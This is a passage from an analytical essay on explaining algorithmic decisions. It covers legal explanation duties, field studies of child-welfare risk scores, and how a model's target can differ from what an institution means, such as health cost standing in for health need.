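The CFPB issued two circulars on these problems, one about complex algorithms and one about its sample forms. The circular on forms, which Compliance Alliance reproduces in part, warned that overly broad or vague reasons do not comply with the law. In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents. The bureau wanted to reduce compliance costs and its own enforcement work. It did not discuss what either circular said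 about reasons.

Withdrawing the guidance did not change Regulation B or remove its official commentary. A later rule amended the regulation from 21 July 2026, but according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the main changes concern discrimination liability, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons. Lenders therefore still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but the CFPB has said it will not prioritise action against those that depart from the withdrawn guidance. A lender that sends vague reasons probably faces less risk than in 2024, at least from the CFPB.

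### Whether any duty reaches the learned categories

The explanations that institutions can already produce could meet most of these duties without naming a single learned category.

| Duty | Status in October 2026 | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can interpret the output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Instructions on accuracy and limits, plus explanations that help staff find errors |
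| Model's role and main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Starting date unclear | An account of how staff used the score and which facts decided the case |
| Logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | In force | A plain description of the procedure and data used, with counterfactuals |
| Principal reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | In force | Faithful attributions, translated into specific factors |

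The GDPR comes closest to requiring more. The Vienna court asked whether a firm must list its profile categories and explain what each means for a person's rating, but the Court of Justice did not adopt those requirements. A network that treats a recent move and a new account as one warning sign is arguably applying a principle to Mr Alvarez's data, so a European applicant in his position could ask for an explanation of that principle. But a court might accept an explanation of how the result would have differed if the applicant had not recently moved, which would leave out how the network combines the move with the new account.

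If the main elements of a decision are facts that the investigator found herself, an explanation under Article 86 would hardly mention the model's categories. Regulation B covers the factors in a lender's decision but does not require the lender to explain how they combine.

An institution may have more to explain if it uses a category as a separate input than if it leaves the same category unnamed inside a neural network. Suppose the lender clusters its customers and adds membership of "cluster 2" to its scoring formula. If membership is a principal reason for refusing Mr Alvarez, the lender has to disclose it, but "cluster 2" is hardly a specific reason. Someone would have to describe the cluster accurately, and analysts may disagree about what its members have in common. A concept bottleneck model would supply a name in advance, but if other information leaked into the concept's score,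 the name would not accurately describe what the lender had scored.

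## What do caseworkers do with a risk score they cannot inspect?

Several American child-protection agencies give staff a risk score without telling them the reasons for it. Researchers have recorded staff meetings and run randomised trials in some of these agencies, and their results show how staff use the score and whether it helps children.

### The decision and the score

American agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected child abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). A hotline worker writes down the allegation. A screener or a small team then decides, often within minutes, whether to screen the report in, which means sending an investigator, or screen it out. An investigation can be traumatic for a family, and agencies can't visit everyone, but a child whose report they screen out may be in danger.

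Some counties give staff a model that predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. Whether removal is the right target is a question of construct validity. In Douglas County, Colorado, the model is a lasso regression with 460 input variables. Like the benefits office's logistic regression, it computes a weighted sum, but the training adds a penalty. It looks for the weights *w* that minimise

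prediction error + λ × Σ|wᵢ|

where the analyst picks λ. The penalty makes small weights not worth keeping, so training sets many of them to exactly zero. In the simplest case, a linear regression on standardised inputs that are unrelated to each other, the penalty takes the same amount off the size of every weight and removes any that are smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.1, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

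When two inputs contain nearly the same information, such as the number of earlier reports and the number of earlier investigations, lasso regression may keep one and drop the other. So someone who has the list of 460 inputs still doesn't know which ones affect the score.

The tool sorts the predictions into twenty groups and displays a number from 1 to 20. The predicted risk rises very unevenly from one number to the next. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, which had a similar tool, the predicted chance of removal was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for 15 and 48 percent for 20. By these predictions, slightly more than half of the children with the top score would stay at home.

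Neither county's model uses the new allegation. Both base the score on the household's history, so a child with a long history can score 20 when the caller describes something minor, and a child with no previous reports can get a low score despite a serious injury.

Anyone with the weights could calculate these scores, as with Ms Meyer's formula. But in the county Grimon and Mills studied, the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which inputs the lasso had kept. Secrecy and a lack of training, rather than the model's complexity, prevent staff from inspecting it.

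### What staff said in Douglas County

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which Douglas County teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk score. All the caseworkers had been told at a three-hour training session that the score was based on past child-welfare and public-benefits records, did not take the new report into account and did not require them to do anything.

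Teams first looked up the family's history, then read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching an initial view, and then took it into account. The process took 12 minutes on average.

Despite the training, many staff had little idea what the score was based on. One thought a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors". Others said they had not read the training materials, or didn't know which records the model used or what the scores meant. Some expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, although the model did not use those records.

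Teams sometimes tried to guess the score before opening it, which is an informal version of Barbiero and colleagues' test of whether someone understands a model. One caseworker guessed 8, asked whether the family had a history, heard that it was "not too bad", and stuck with 8, but the score was 15. Staff did better with extreme cases, correctly expecting families with dozens of earlier reports to score high.

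When a score matched the team's view, staff noted the agreement and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score, so the score is a poor safeguard against mistakes that the model and the team share.

Staff found mid-range scores frustrating. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another said such scores were useless. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal for each score, which was below 5 percent for every score under 9. A team could have used these percentages to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, but nobody in the transcripts discussed them. The workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have ignored the percentages too. Staff needed help interpreting the score, which an explanation of the model's inner workings would not have given them.

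When a score contradicted their judgement, caseworkers usually looked for reasons why it was wrong. They argued that the model gave too much weight to the past, exaggerated particular risk factors or lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Other teams pointed out that a family was already seeing a social worker, or that the score reflected allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight.

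Other objections were guesses that caseworkers had no way to check. Several thought that a parent's drinking had inflated a score. A faithful attribution could have shown whether records of alcohol abuse had raised that family's score.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and detected no association (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). But the estimate was imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of an investigation being anywhere from about 0.4 times to nearly twice as high when the score is ten points higher. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores had little influence, because they show what staff did after seeing the scores.

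The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed, and in both, the score led staff to reconsider facts they already had. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was uncomfortable with doing nothing more, so the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

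The transcripts don't show whether staff were right to dismiss the other scores, because they don't include what later happened to the children. Researchers also recorded them soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew they were being recorded. A larger trial in the same county, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, found that staff with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

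A lasso regression is one of the simpler models an agency could use with hundreds of inputs, yet the people who used this one didn't understand it. Choosing a simple model, as Rudin advises, would not have been enough here without also teaching the staff what was in it.

### Fewer injuries, but no closer match with the score

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in another Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The screening team used the same screen for every household, but it showed the score only for a randomly chosen group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so the researchers could compare children whose scores were shown throughout the trial with children whose scores were never shown.

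They then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions involving injuries by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

These results are promising but fragile. The injury result just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the index just passes it. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not how they would combine them, and some other ways of doing so gave weaker results. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills (2025) put the fall in injuries at 29 percent. In the later paper, they also withdraw a highly significant result about inequality between groups of children because a statistical software problem had produced it.

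If the improvement is real, teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They were not following the score, since they investigated about 30 percent of children with or without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. When teams had the score, the children they screened out later had fewer of the relevant hospital visits, though the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

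Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes from teams' discussions. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned siblings or custody arrangements 4.1 percentage points more often (p = 0.059) and used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often (p = 0.039). The model did not use the new allegation, so the researchers suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed.

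This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers chose the words to match their own ideas about how the tool might help. When they let a computer sort the notes into 131 topics, the topics were only slightly better than chance at identifying which teams had seen a score, with an AUC of about 0.55.

Nearly all the improvement came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation better, because a summary of the family's history should help most when there is a lot to think about.

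A simpler possibility, which Grimon and Mills say they can't rule out, is that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to take the family's history seriously. For 11 percent of the children in the group with access, staff tried to look up the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the control group. This suggests that opening the tool wasn't enough and staff had to see a score, but it doesn't show that the score had to be the right one.

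### Two other studies

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

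Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors acted more in line with the score. The fall in later reports suggests that this helped, but more foster care placements may explain some of it. Foster care takes children out of the homes that people had been reporting, so it could reduce new reports even if the placements were unnecessary. Hospital records, which Grimon and Mills used, are less affected by this problem.

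*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines screening teams of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the tool could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The paper reports that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and send more cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The effects were small and faded, although teams consulted the score more often over time.

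This study is much weaker evidence than the trials. Morning and afternoon teams handled different mixes of reports, and the researchers could not compare the teams before the tool was in use because the timestamps were unreliable. The draft is also inconsistent, describing a fall in investigations of low-risk reports in the abstract but a rise in another passage. Vaithianathan led the tool's development, so a replication by people who were not involved in it would be valuable.

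The display staff saw coloured each score from green to red. Teams were more likely to investigate a child whose predicted risk was just above the line between orange and red than one just below it, although the risks were almost the same. If this effect is real, staff were reacting partly to the colour. But it could be a chance result, because the other colour changes made no difference or, in one case, had the opposite effect.

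Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make staff rely more on the score, for example by requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring report unless they give a reason for an exception. Grimon and Mills's results suggest that such a rule might achieve little. In their control group, children who scored 20 but whom teams had screened out later did almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the index of hospital visits. When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1. The teams had apparently identified many of the children in danger without a rule, so forcing them to investigate the other high-scoring children would have added work for little benefit.

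### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the best-known of these tools since August 2016. The tool's first version predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the child again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that later versions dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

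Until February 2019, a technical fault often set input variables to zero when they should have been higher. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares the scores staff saw with those the model would have produced from the correct data. The displayed scores tended to be too low. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in the county's databases.

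For example, suppose a logistic regression adds 0.3 to *z* for each earlier report, and the computer records a family's six earlier reports as zero. This lowers *z* from −0.7 to −2.5 and the predicted risk from 33 percent to 8 percent. From the score alone, a screener would think the child was fairly safe. The screener would have to open the family's file to see the six reports.

Opening the files seems to have helped the screeners in Allegheny. Among reports with the same displayed score, they were more likely to recommend an investigation when the score was too low. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experienced workers were better at this than newer ones. They cite an earlier study of the same scoring fault, which also found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

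These results don't show that staff noticed the errors, because a screener who ignored the score and read the file would have made the same decisions. Either way, the children were protected because staff had the facts as well as the score derived from them, much as access to the source text helped people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

The county's procedure may have helped. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a screener gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then saw the report with the score and made the final decision. By default, a removal score of 18 or more led to an investigation, but a supervisor could override that default.

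Cheng and colleagues also compared the actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. Investigation rates for Black and white children differed by 9 percent in the actual decisions and would have differed by 20 percent with the score alone. The researchers conclude from interviews and observations that staff considered each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

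Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in screening and in removals from home. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The tool may have narrowed the gap left by unaided staff, and staff may have kept it narrower than the tool alone would have. But a smaller gap does not show that decisions about individual children were better.

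### Why the results differ

The three best-documented sites differed in several ways that could affect how useful a score is.

| | Douglas County | Grimon and Mills's county | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hours | Examples of cases that the score should not decide | Three hours |
| When staff saw the score | After an initial discussion | After hearing the report, before deliberating | After the screener's own recommendation |
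| Who decided | A team of caseworkers | A team of about five | A screener, then a supervisor |
| Knowledge of the inputs | Some staff did not know them | Staff knew them | Training covered how the model was built |
| Main evidence | Transcripts on 207 reports | Randomised trial with 4,681 children | Records of past decisions |

Knowledge of the inputs is the difference that matters most for understanding. Grimon and Mills say that staff in their trial knew what went into the model and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score only summarised a family's history. This is close to functional transparency, since staff knew what kind of information the rules used but not the weights.

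But Douglas County's training also told staff that the score left out the new report, and many remembered this. They used it mainly to justify dismissing scores they disagreed with. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the same limitation may have led teams to look harder at the new report. Knowing what a model leaves out can therefore lead to either response, and it isn't clear that better knowledge of the inputs explains the better results.

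The timing of the score may matter as much. The Douglas County teams had already reached a view when they opened the score, so they had something to defend. In the other Colorado county, a supervisor usually looked up the score after someone had read out the allegation, and the team then deliberated. A score seen before the discussion can shape what people talk about, rather than only confirm or challenge a decision they have already made. But staff who see the score early may fix on it before they have thought about the case. There is no sign of this in the trial, since the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children.

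Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams treated different groups of children more equally when they had the score, but couldn't tell whether larger teams also prevented more harm. The county didn't assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. In both Colorado counties, staff did not investigate high-scoring children noticeably more often than low-scoring ones. Eiermann and colleagues took this as evidence that the scores rarely changed decisions. If Grimon and Mills had measured only this, they might have concluded the same about their own tool. They detected a benefit because they also tracked the children's hospital records. The Douglas County transcripts show that teams seldom reversed a decision, but they can't show whether a score affected the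 next discussion or helped any child.

Statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, also limits the comparison. Grimon and Mills estimate that their study had about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals from home, so it would usually have missed a real change of that size. They add that the pandemic disrupted the larger Douglas County trial and left it too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, so the absence of a proven benefit there doesn't mean that the score failed.

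### Whether staff need an explanation to benefit

Grimon and Mills's trial is the best evidence that people can benefit from a score without knowing the reasons for it. If its main result holds up, caseworkers made better decisions with scores that nobody had explained to them individually. They did so by combining the scores with facts the model lacked. An agency that waited for a full explanation of every score might deprive children of those better decisions.

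Staff in the trial knew what the model predicted, what kinds of record it used and that its score didn't take the new allegation into account, so the trial doesn't show that they could have managed without any understanding of the model. A team that believed the score included the allegation might have trusted a low number and screened out an injured child.

These trials also can't show whether an explanation would have increased the benefit, because they only compared having a score with having none. Laboratory experiments have compared scores with and without explanations, with mixed results, but unlike caseworkers, their participants seldom have a family's file and several colleagues to consult.

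In 2021 Alexandra Zytek and others described Sibyl, a display they had developed with child-welfare screeners to show how much each factor contributed to a child's risk score. They tested it in small user studies, which can show whether screeners find the display usable but not whether it protects children.

The Douglas County transcripts suggest that such a display could correct some of the caseworkers' misunderstandings. A caseworker who blamed a high score on a parent's drinking could see whether any record of alcohol abuse had counted. One who expected a criminal record to raise the score would see that criminal records weren't among the factors. But a team given a list of factors still wouldn't know what to do about a score of 12. To help with that decision, the agency could display the chance of removal more prominently than the score and say what level of risk it considers serious.

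An explanation could also do harm. Grimon and Mills suspect that their tool worked partly because it was simple and left staff free to think about the new allegation. Given an explanation, a team with 12 minutes for each report might spend several of them discussing why the model had counted an old investigation, when the score had already summarised that history.

A trial could test this by randomly assigning households to a score alone or a score with its main reasons, and comparing the children's hospital records. It would have to be large, because Grimon and Mills, with 4,681 children, could only just detect the effect of having a score at all. If adding reasons had half that effect, a trial would need about four times as many children, or almost 19,000, to detect it equally well.

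## Does the model's category mean what the institution means by it?

A child-removal score predicts whether an agency will take a child from home, which depends on the agency's practices as well as on the danger to the child. Someone who reads a high score as "this child is in danger" is treating the model's category as the institution's, and the two may not match. Telling caseworkers why a child's score is high would not tell them whether the score predicts the right thing.

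### Members, grounds and consequences

Suppose caseworkers interview 1,000 of the benefits office's clients and find that 100 of them need help now. A model that uses only the records flags 100 clients, and 80 people are in both groups.

| | Need help now | Don't need help now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model and the caseworkers agree on 96 percent of the 1,000 clients. But a model that flagged nobody would agree with the caseworkers on 90 percent, because most clients don't need help. Of the 100 who do, the model misses 20. Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.78.

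Two categories can also contain the same people for different reasons. Suppose a better model flags the same 100 clients as the caseworkers. The caseworkers chose them because they are about to lose their homes, while the model flags anyone who has missed two rent payments. The lists match only while the clients about to lose their homes are also the ones who have missed two payments. If the office starts paying rent directly to landlords, nobody misses a payment and the model flags no one, although some clients still face eviction because the owner is selling the building.

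The model's category and the institution's can include the same people for the same reasons and still have different consequences for them. For example, when caseworkers judge that a client needs help, the housing team calls her. If the model's flag sends her file to a fraud investigator, the two categories mean very different things to her.

### Construct validity

Nobody can measure need directly, the way a nurse measures a patient's height with a ruler. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call this kind of abstraction, which people have to infer from what they can observe, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. They divide it into seven aspects, which the benefits office could test by asking these questions about a score for need.

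| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to someone who knows the clients? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover everything that belongs to need, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of need that have held up in tests? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else, such as nationality, more closely than need would explain? |
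| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model didn't use, such as evictions? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers expect of need, for example that it rises after a job loss? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to clients and to the office when staff use it? |

A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model that estimated teachers' effectiveness from their students' test scores rated him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the ratings probably reflected something else.

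A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, and comparing it with similar scores may not reveal this. In COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably be similar to other scores built on arrests, because they share this flaw.

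The usual accuracy test has a similar weakness. It compares the model's output with the target, so it can't show that the target is wrong. In Amsterdam, a model could have reproduced past investigators' marks perfectly and still have measured only what made the investigators suspicious.

### How "quality" became a credit score

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a vague aim turns into a target. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company with a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

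Staff at CarCorp had different ideas of quality, but agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They decided that a lead was good for a dealer if that dealer would finance the customer, and planned to match each customer with a suitable dealer. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the company lacked the data to predict which customers a dealer would finance. Market research suggested that people with a credit score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

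CarCorp had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many of these ranges ran from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff. The data scientist's models did little better than chance at sorting the people in that range, and the company halted the project.

Each step was reasonable, but together they changed who would count as a good customer. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the first plan, but under the second, people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. The first plan would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that it was fairer. The team never explicitly debated such questions. The choice of target depended much more on what data the company had and what it would cost to buy more.

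CarCorp's difficulties exposed the substitution, which is easy to miss when a project runs smoothly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that measures "creditworthiness" as the probability of a missed payment. The paper notes that developers can test a target by checking whether it predicts related outcomes. The bank could check, for instance, whether people who miss one payment usually go on to default or mostly just forgot the date.

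### Health costs and health needs

American health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used model that predicted the cost of a patient's care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The paper cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

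Cost depends on how easily a patient can get care as well as on how ill they are, though by some measures of accuracy it looked like a good proxy for health. Because access was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients. Suppose two patients have the same illness, and full treatment would cost $10,000 a year. One gets all of it, while the other lives far from a doctor and gets 60 percent. A perfectly accurate model of cost predicts $10,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second, so a more powerful model would not fix the problem. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, the second patient qualifies only when ill enough to need more than $13,333 of treatment.

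Jacobs and Wallach show that cost fails several of their tests as a measure of health. It fails on content because it reflects access to care as well as health. It fails the discriminant test because Black Americans' poorer average health should have led the model to select more of them, not fewer. Patients with the same predicted cost also differed in health, which counts against predictive validity. Explaining individual scores would probably not have revealed these problems, because a faithful explanation would have cited a patient's past costs, and a doctor might well have found that sensible.

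Other researchers proposed ways to prevent such errors. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus want developers to map the causes behind their data, including factors the data don't record, such as access to care. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) argues that the error would likely not have happened if Black people with experience of the health system had helped define the problem. Both ideas are plausible, though a missing factor is much easier to spot after an error than before it.

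### High risk and large benefit

Predicting illness instead of cost would still leave a second assumption in place. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, these programmes want the patients who will benefit most, and the models assume that those are the patients with the greatest needs. But the benefit of helping someone is a difference between two risks:

benefit = risk of a bad outcome without help − risk with help

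Suppose a hospital has 100 places in a programme meant to prevent emergency admissions, and two groups of 100 patients who could fill them.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Group B | 30% | 15% | 15 |

A model that ranks patients by risk gives every place in the hospital's programme to group A. But patients in group A may have an advanced illness that a weekly phone call can't change, while those in group B may often forget their medicine and so benefit more from the call. If the programme instead cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the patients at highest risk would also benefit most. The hospital has to find out whether its own programme helps the highest-risk patients most.

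Ordinary records are a poor guide to how much the help achieves, because they show how each patient did with it or without it, never both. Doctors also choose whom to help, so the patients who get help differ from the start from those who don't. A model trained on such records may give a low risk to people whom the help was keeping well. The hospital could instead assign places at random among similar patients and compare the results. It might still put the sickest first if it thinks they have the strongest claim, but it should know how many more admissions that choice would lead to.

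The same distinction applies to δ sepsis, whose high death rate doesn't show that its members would respond differently to a treatment.

### Heavy and light cases in a Danish job centre

In the health-cost case, the institution at least had records of illness it could have used. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a distinction that staff deliberately kept out of the records. They spent four weeks, spread over seven months, observing and interviewing seven caseworkers at a large Danish job centre. The caseworkers had to assign most of the benefit recipients in the study to one of two legal groups. People in group 2.2 are "ready to work", meaning they could take a full-time job within three months. People in group 2.3 have problems besides unemployment, such as illness or addiction, and first take part in activities meant to bring them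 closer to work.

The caseworkers found these groups too coarse and privately divided them further, often into "heavy" and "light" cases. A light 2.3 might manage a part-time job, or even become ready to work with the right support, but neither was very realistic for a heavy 2.3.

These labels affected what happened to people. One caseworker invited only "the best 2.3's" to a course on job skills. Another had a "heavy" client in 2.2 who found it hard to get up in the morning. The law required this client to apply for two jobs a week, but the caseworker let her send two applications in two weeks instead of reporting her to the team that could stop her payments.

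None of these labels went into the files. Clients have a right to read their files, and the caseworkers did not want them to find the word "heavy" there. They also worried that outsiders would misread a label, or that it would stay with someone who had since changed. One caseworker took over a client whom a colleague had described as aggressive, and did not find him aggressive at all.

Meanwhile, computer scientists in the same research project were trying to predict long-term unemployment from the centre's records. The records seldom showed why caseworkers had moved people between groups. The most common reason on file for ending a placement was "other" or a change to another group.

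A model trained on these records could not learn the split between heavy and light directly, because no file contains it. It might partly reconstruct the split from other facts, such as how long someone has been out of work. But Petersen and colleagues don't know whether caseworkers consider everyone who is long-term unemployed heavy, and without recorded labels nobody could measure how accurate the reconstruction was. Some of the caseworkers' evidence, such as the smell of alcohol at a meeting, may not be in the records at all.

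Asking staff to write the labels down would not fully solve the problem, because it would turn a provisional judgement among colleagues into a lasting record about a client, which the caseworkers wanted to avoid. Their worry seems reasonable, given that Rotterdam's model treated a note about low self-esteem as grounds for suspicion. The study covered only seven caseworkers at one centre, so it can't show how common such private categories are.

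Petersen and colleagues suggest using AI to find and organise case records instead of predicting people's futures. In an earlier project they describe, caseworkers wanted predictions of delays, such as how long a client's medical records would take to arrive. This could help with a problem at the centre, where caseworkers placed some people in the wrong group because documents were missing.

### What a tender leaves out

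An institution's meaning can also get lost before anyone builds the model. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "misabstraction" for a simplification that omits something essential and causes problems once people use the result in practice. The paper examines a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system that recommends skills-based matches between jobseekers and vacancies.

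The tender promises better search and matching results, but sets no measure of quality and no minimum the system must reach. It lets caseworkers send the supplier feedback on matches, but doesn't make clear whether they will be able to see why the system proposed a match. It gives jobseekers no way to complain about the system. Although it covers security and privacy in detail, it doesn't mention discrimination law.

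The missing measure of quality is the most direct reason to doubt that the model's category means what the institution means by a good match. A caseworker might call a job a good match because the client can get there by bus and do the work with a bad back. If the contract doesn't define a good match, the institution ends up using the supplier's definition.

The other gaps make such a mismatch harder to notice. Without separate results for each group of jobseekers, UWV may not learn that the system works worse for some groups. Caseworkers who can't interpret the matches will struggle to report a pattern, and developers may take the lack of reports to mean that the system is working well.

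De Troya and colleagues studied a system that did not yet exist, so they could identify risks but not harms. Some of the gaps may also matter less than they appear to. Discrimination law binds UWV whether or not a tender mentions it, and the researchers accept that the service may already have a complaints procedure.

### When the institution's category is the weaker one

Institutional categories can be inconsistent too, although this section has so far treated them as the standard. The Danish caseworkers often considered people unfit for work but put them in 2.2 because they lacked the medical documents to justify 2.3. One such client had not worked for eight years. People's categories can also change when their health does not. Denmark had earlier cut the number of groups from five to two, and the government wanted to move another 20,700 people from 2.3 towards 2.2.

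The caseworkers' private labels were also a loose standard. Their "heavy" 2.2s included people who were difficult to help, did not want to work or smelled of alcohol, so a model that classifies people differently isn't necessarily wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach quote a dilemma about new measures. People distrust a new measure that departs from the established one, but a new measure that matches it exactly is probably unnecessary. They conclude that a new measure should deviate only slightly, and with good reasons. This is sensible advice when the old measure is sound, but I think it is too cautious when the old measure is flawed. In the health-cost case, for example, the correction would have more than doubled the percentage of patients getting extra help who were Black.

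In the example of the 1,000 clients, the model may have been wrong about the 20 people whom only it flagged, or the caseworkers may have overlooked these people's trouble, much as radiologists' reports left out patterns that were visible in the scans. Suppose that within six months 12 of these 20 people lose their homes, compared with 5 of the 20 whom only the caseworkers picked. The caseworkers probably helped the people they picked, which may be why fewer of them became homeless, so the difference doesn't show that the model's judgement was better. For a fair comparison, the office would have to record both judgements in advance and then offer both groups the same help.

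### Evidence and authority for a change

Before an office rewrites a category to match the neat groups a model has found, it should check that the new group reappears in other years and other offices; the sepsis clusters often did not. It should also check that the group predicts something that doesn't depend on staff's earlier opinions, such as evictions rather than investigators' marks.

The best evidence would come from a trial of different responses. Suppose the office randomly chose whether the housing team or an investigator contacted each flagged client first. If a call from the housing team helped people sleeping on friends' sofas find homes much sooner, but didn't do the same for other flagged clients, the office would have good reason to treat the people on sofas as a separate category. Staff would then need a description that let them recognise new members. The office should also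 ask the clients, who may know an explanation that isn't in any file.

Evidence can't settle what the institution ought to care about. "Need" can mean how badly someone is suffering or how much they would benefit from help, and a good measure of one may be a bad measure of the other. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness, which people understand in conflicting ways. They argue that people should debate such differences openly as questions of value, because those most affected can't easily take part when the dispute is about mathematics.

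Who may change a category depends on where it comes from. An investigator can disregard a flag in a single case, and her manager can change the cut-off. Danish law defines groups 2.2 and 2.3, so neither a job centre nor its software supplier has the authority to replace them. Caseworkers can still apply a legal category less strictly in practice, as the one who halved her client's job applications did, but she knew she was breaking the rule.

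People without formal authority often make the decision anyway. At CarCorp, business analysts and data scientists settled on the score of 500. At UWV, the officials who wrote the tender determined what suppliers would learn about the service's work. De Troya and colleagues call such choices political, even when the people who make them don't realise how much power they have. Changing a model's target from cost to illness changes which patients get help, even though it may look like a technical repair. The people who are accountable for the programme should therefore approve the target themselves, after hearing from the patients it will affect.

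## Do people need to understand the model to understand their own work?
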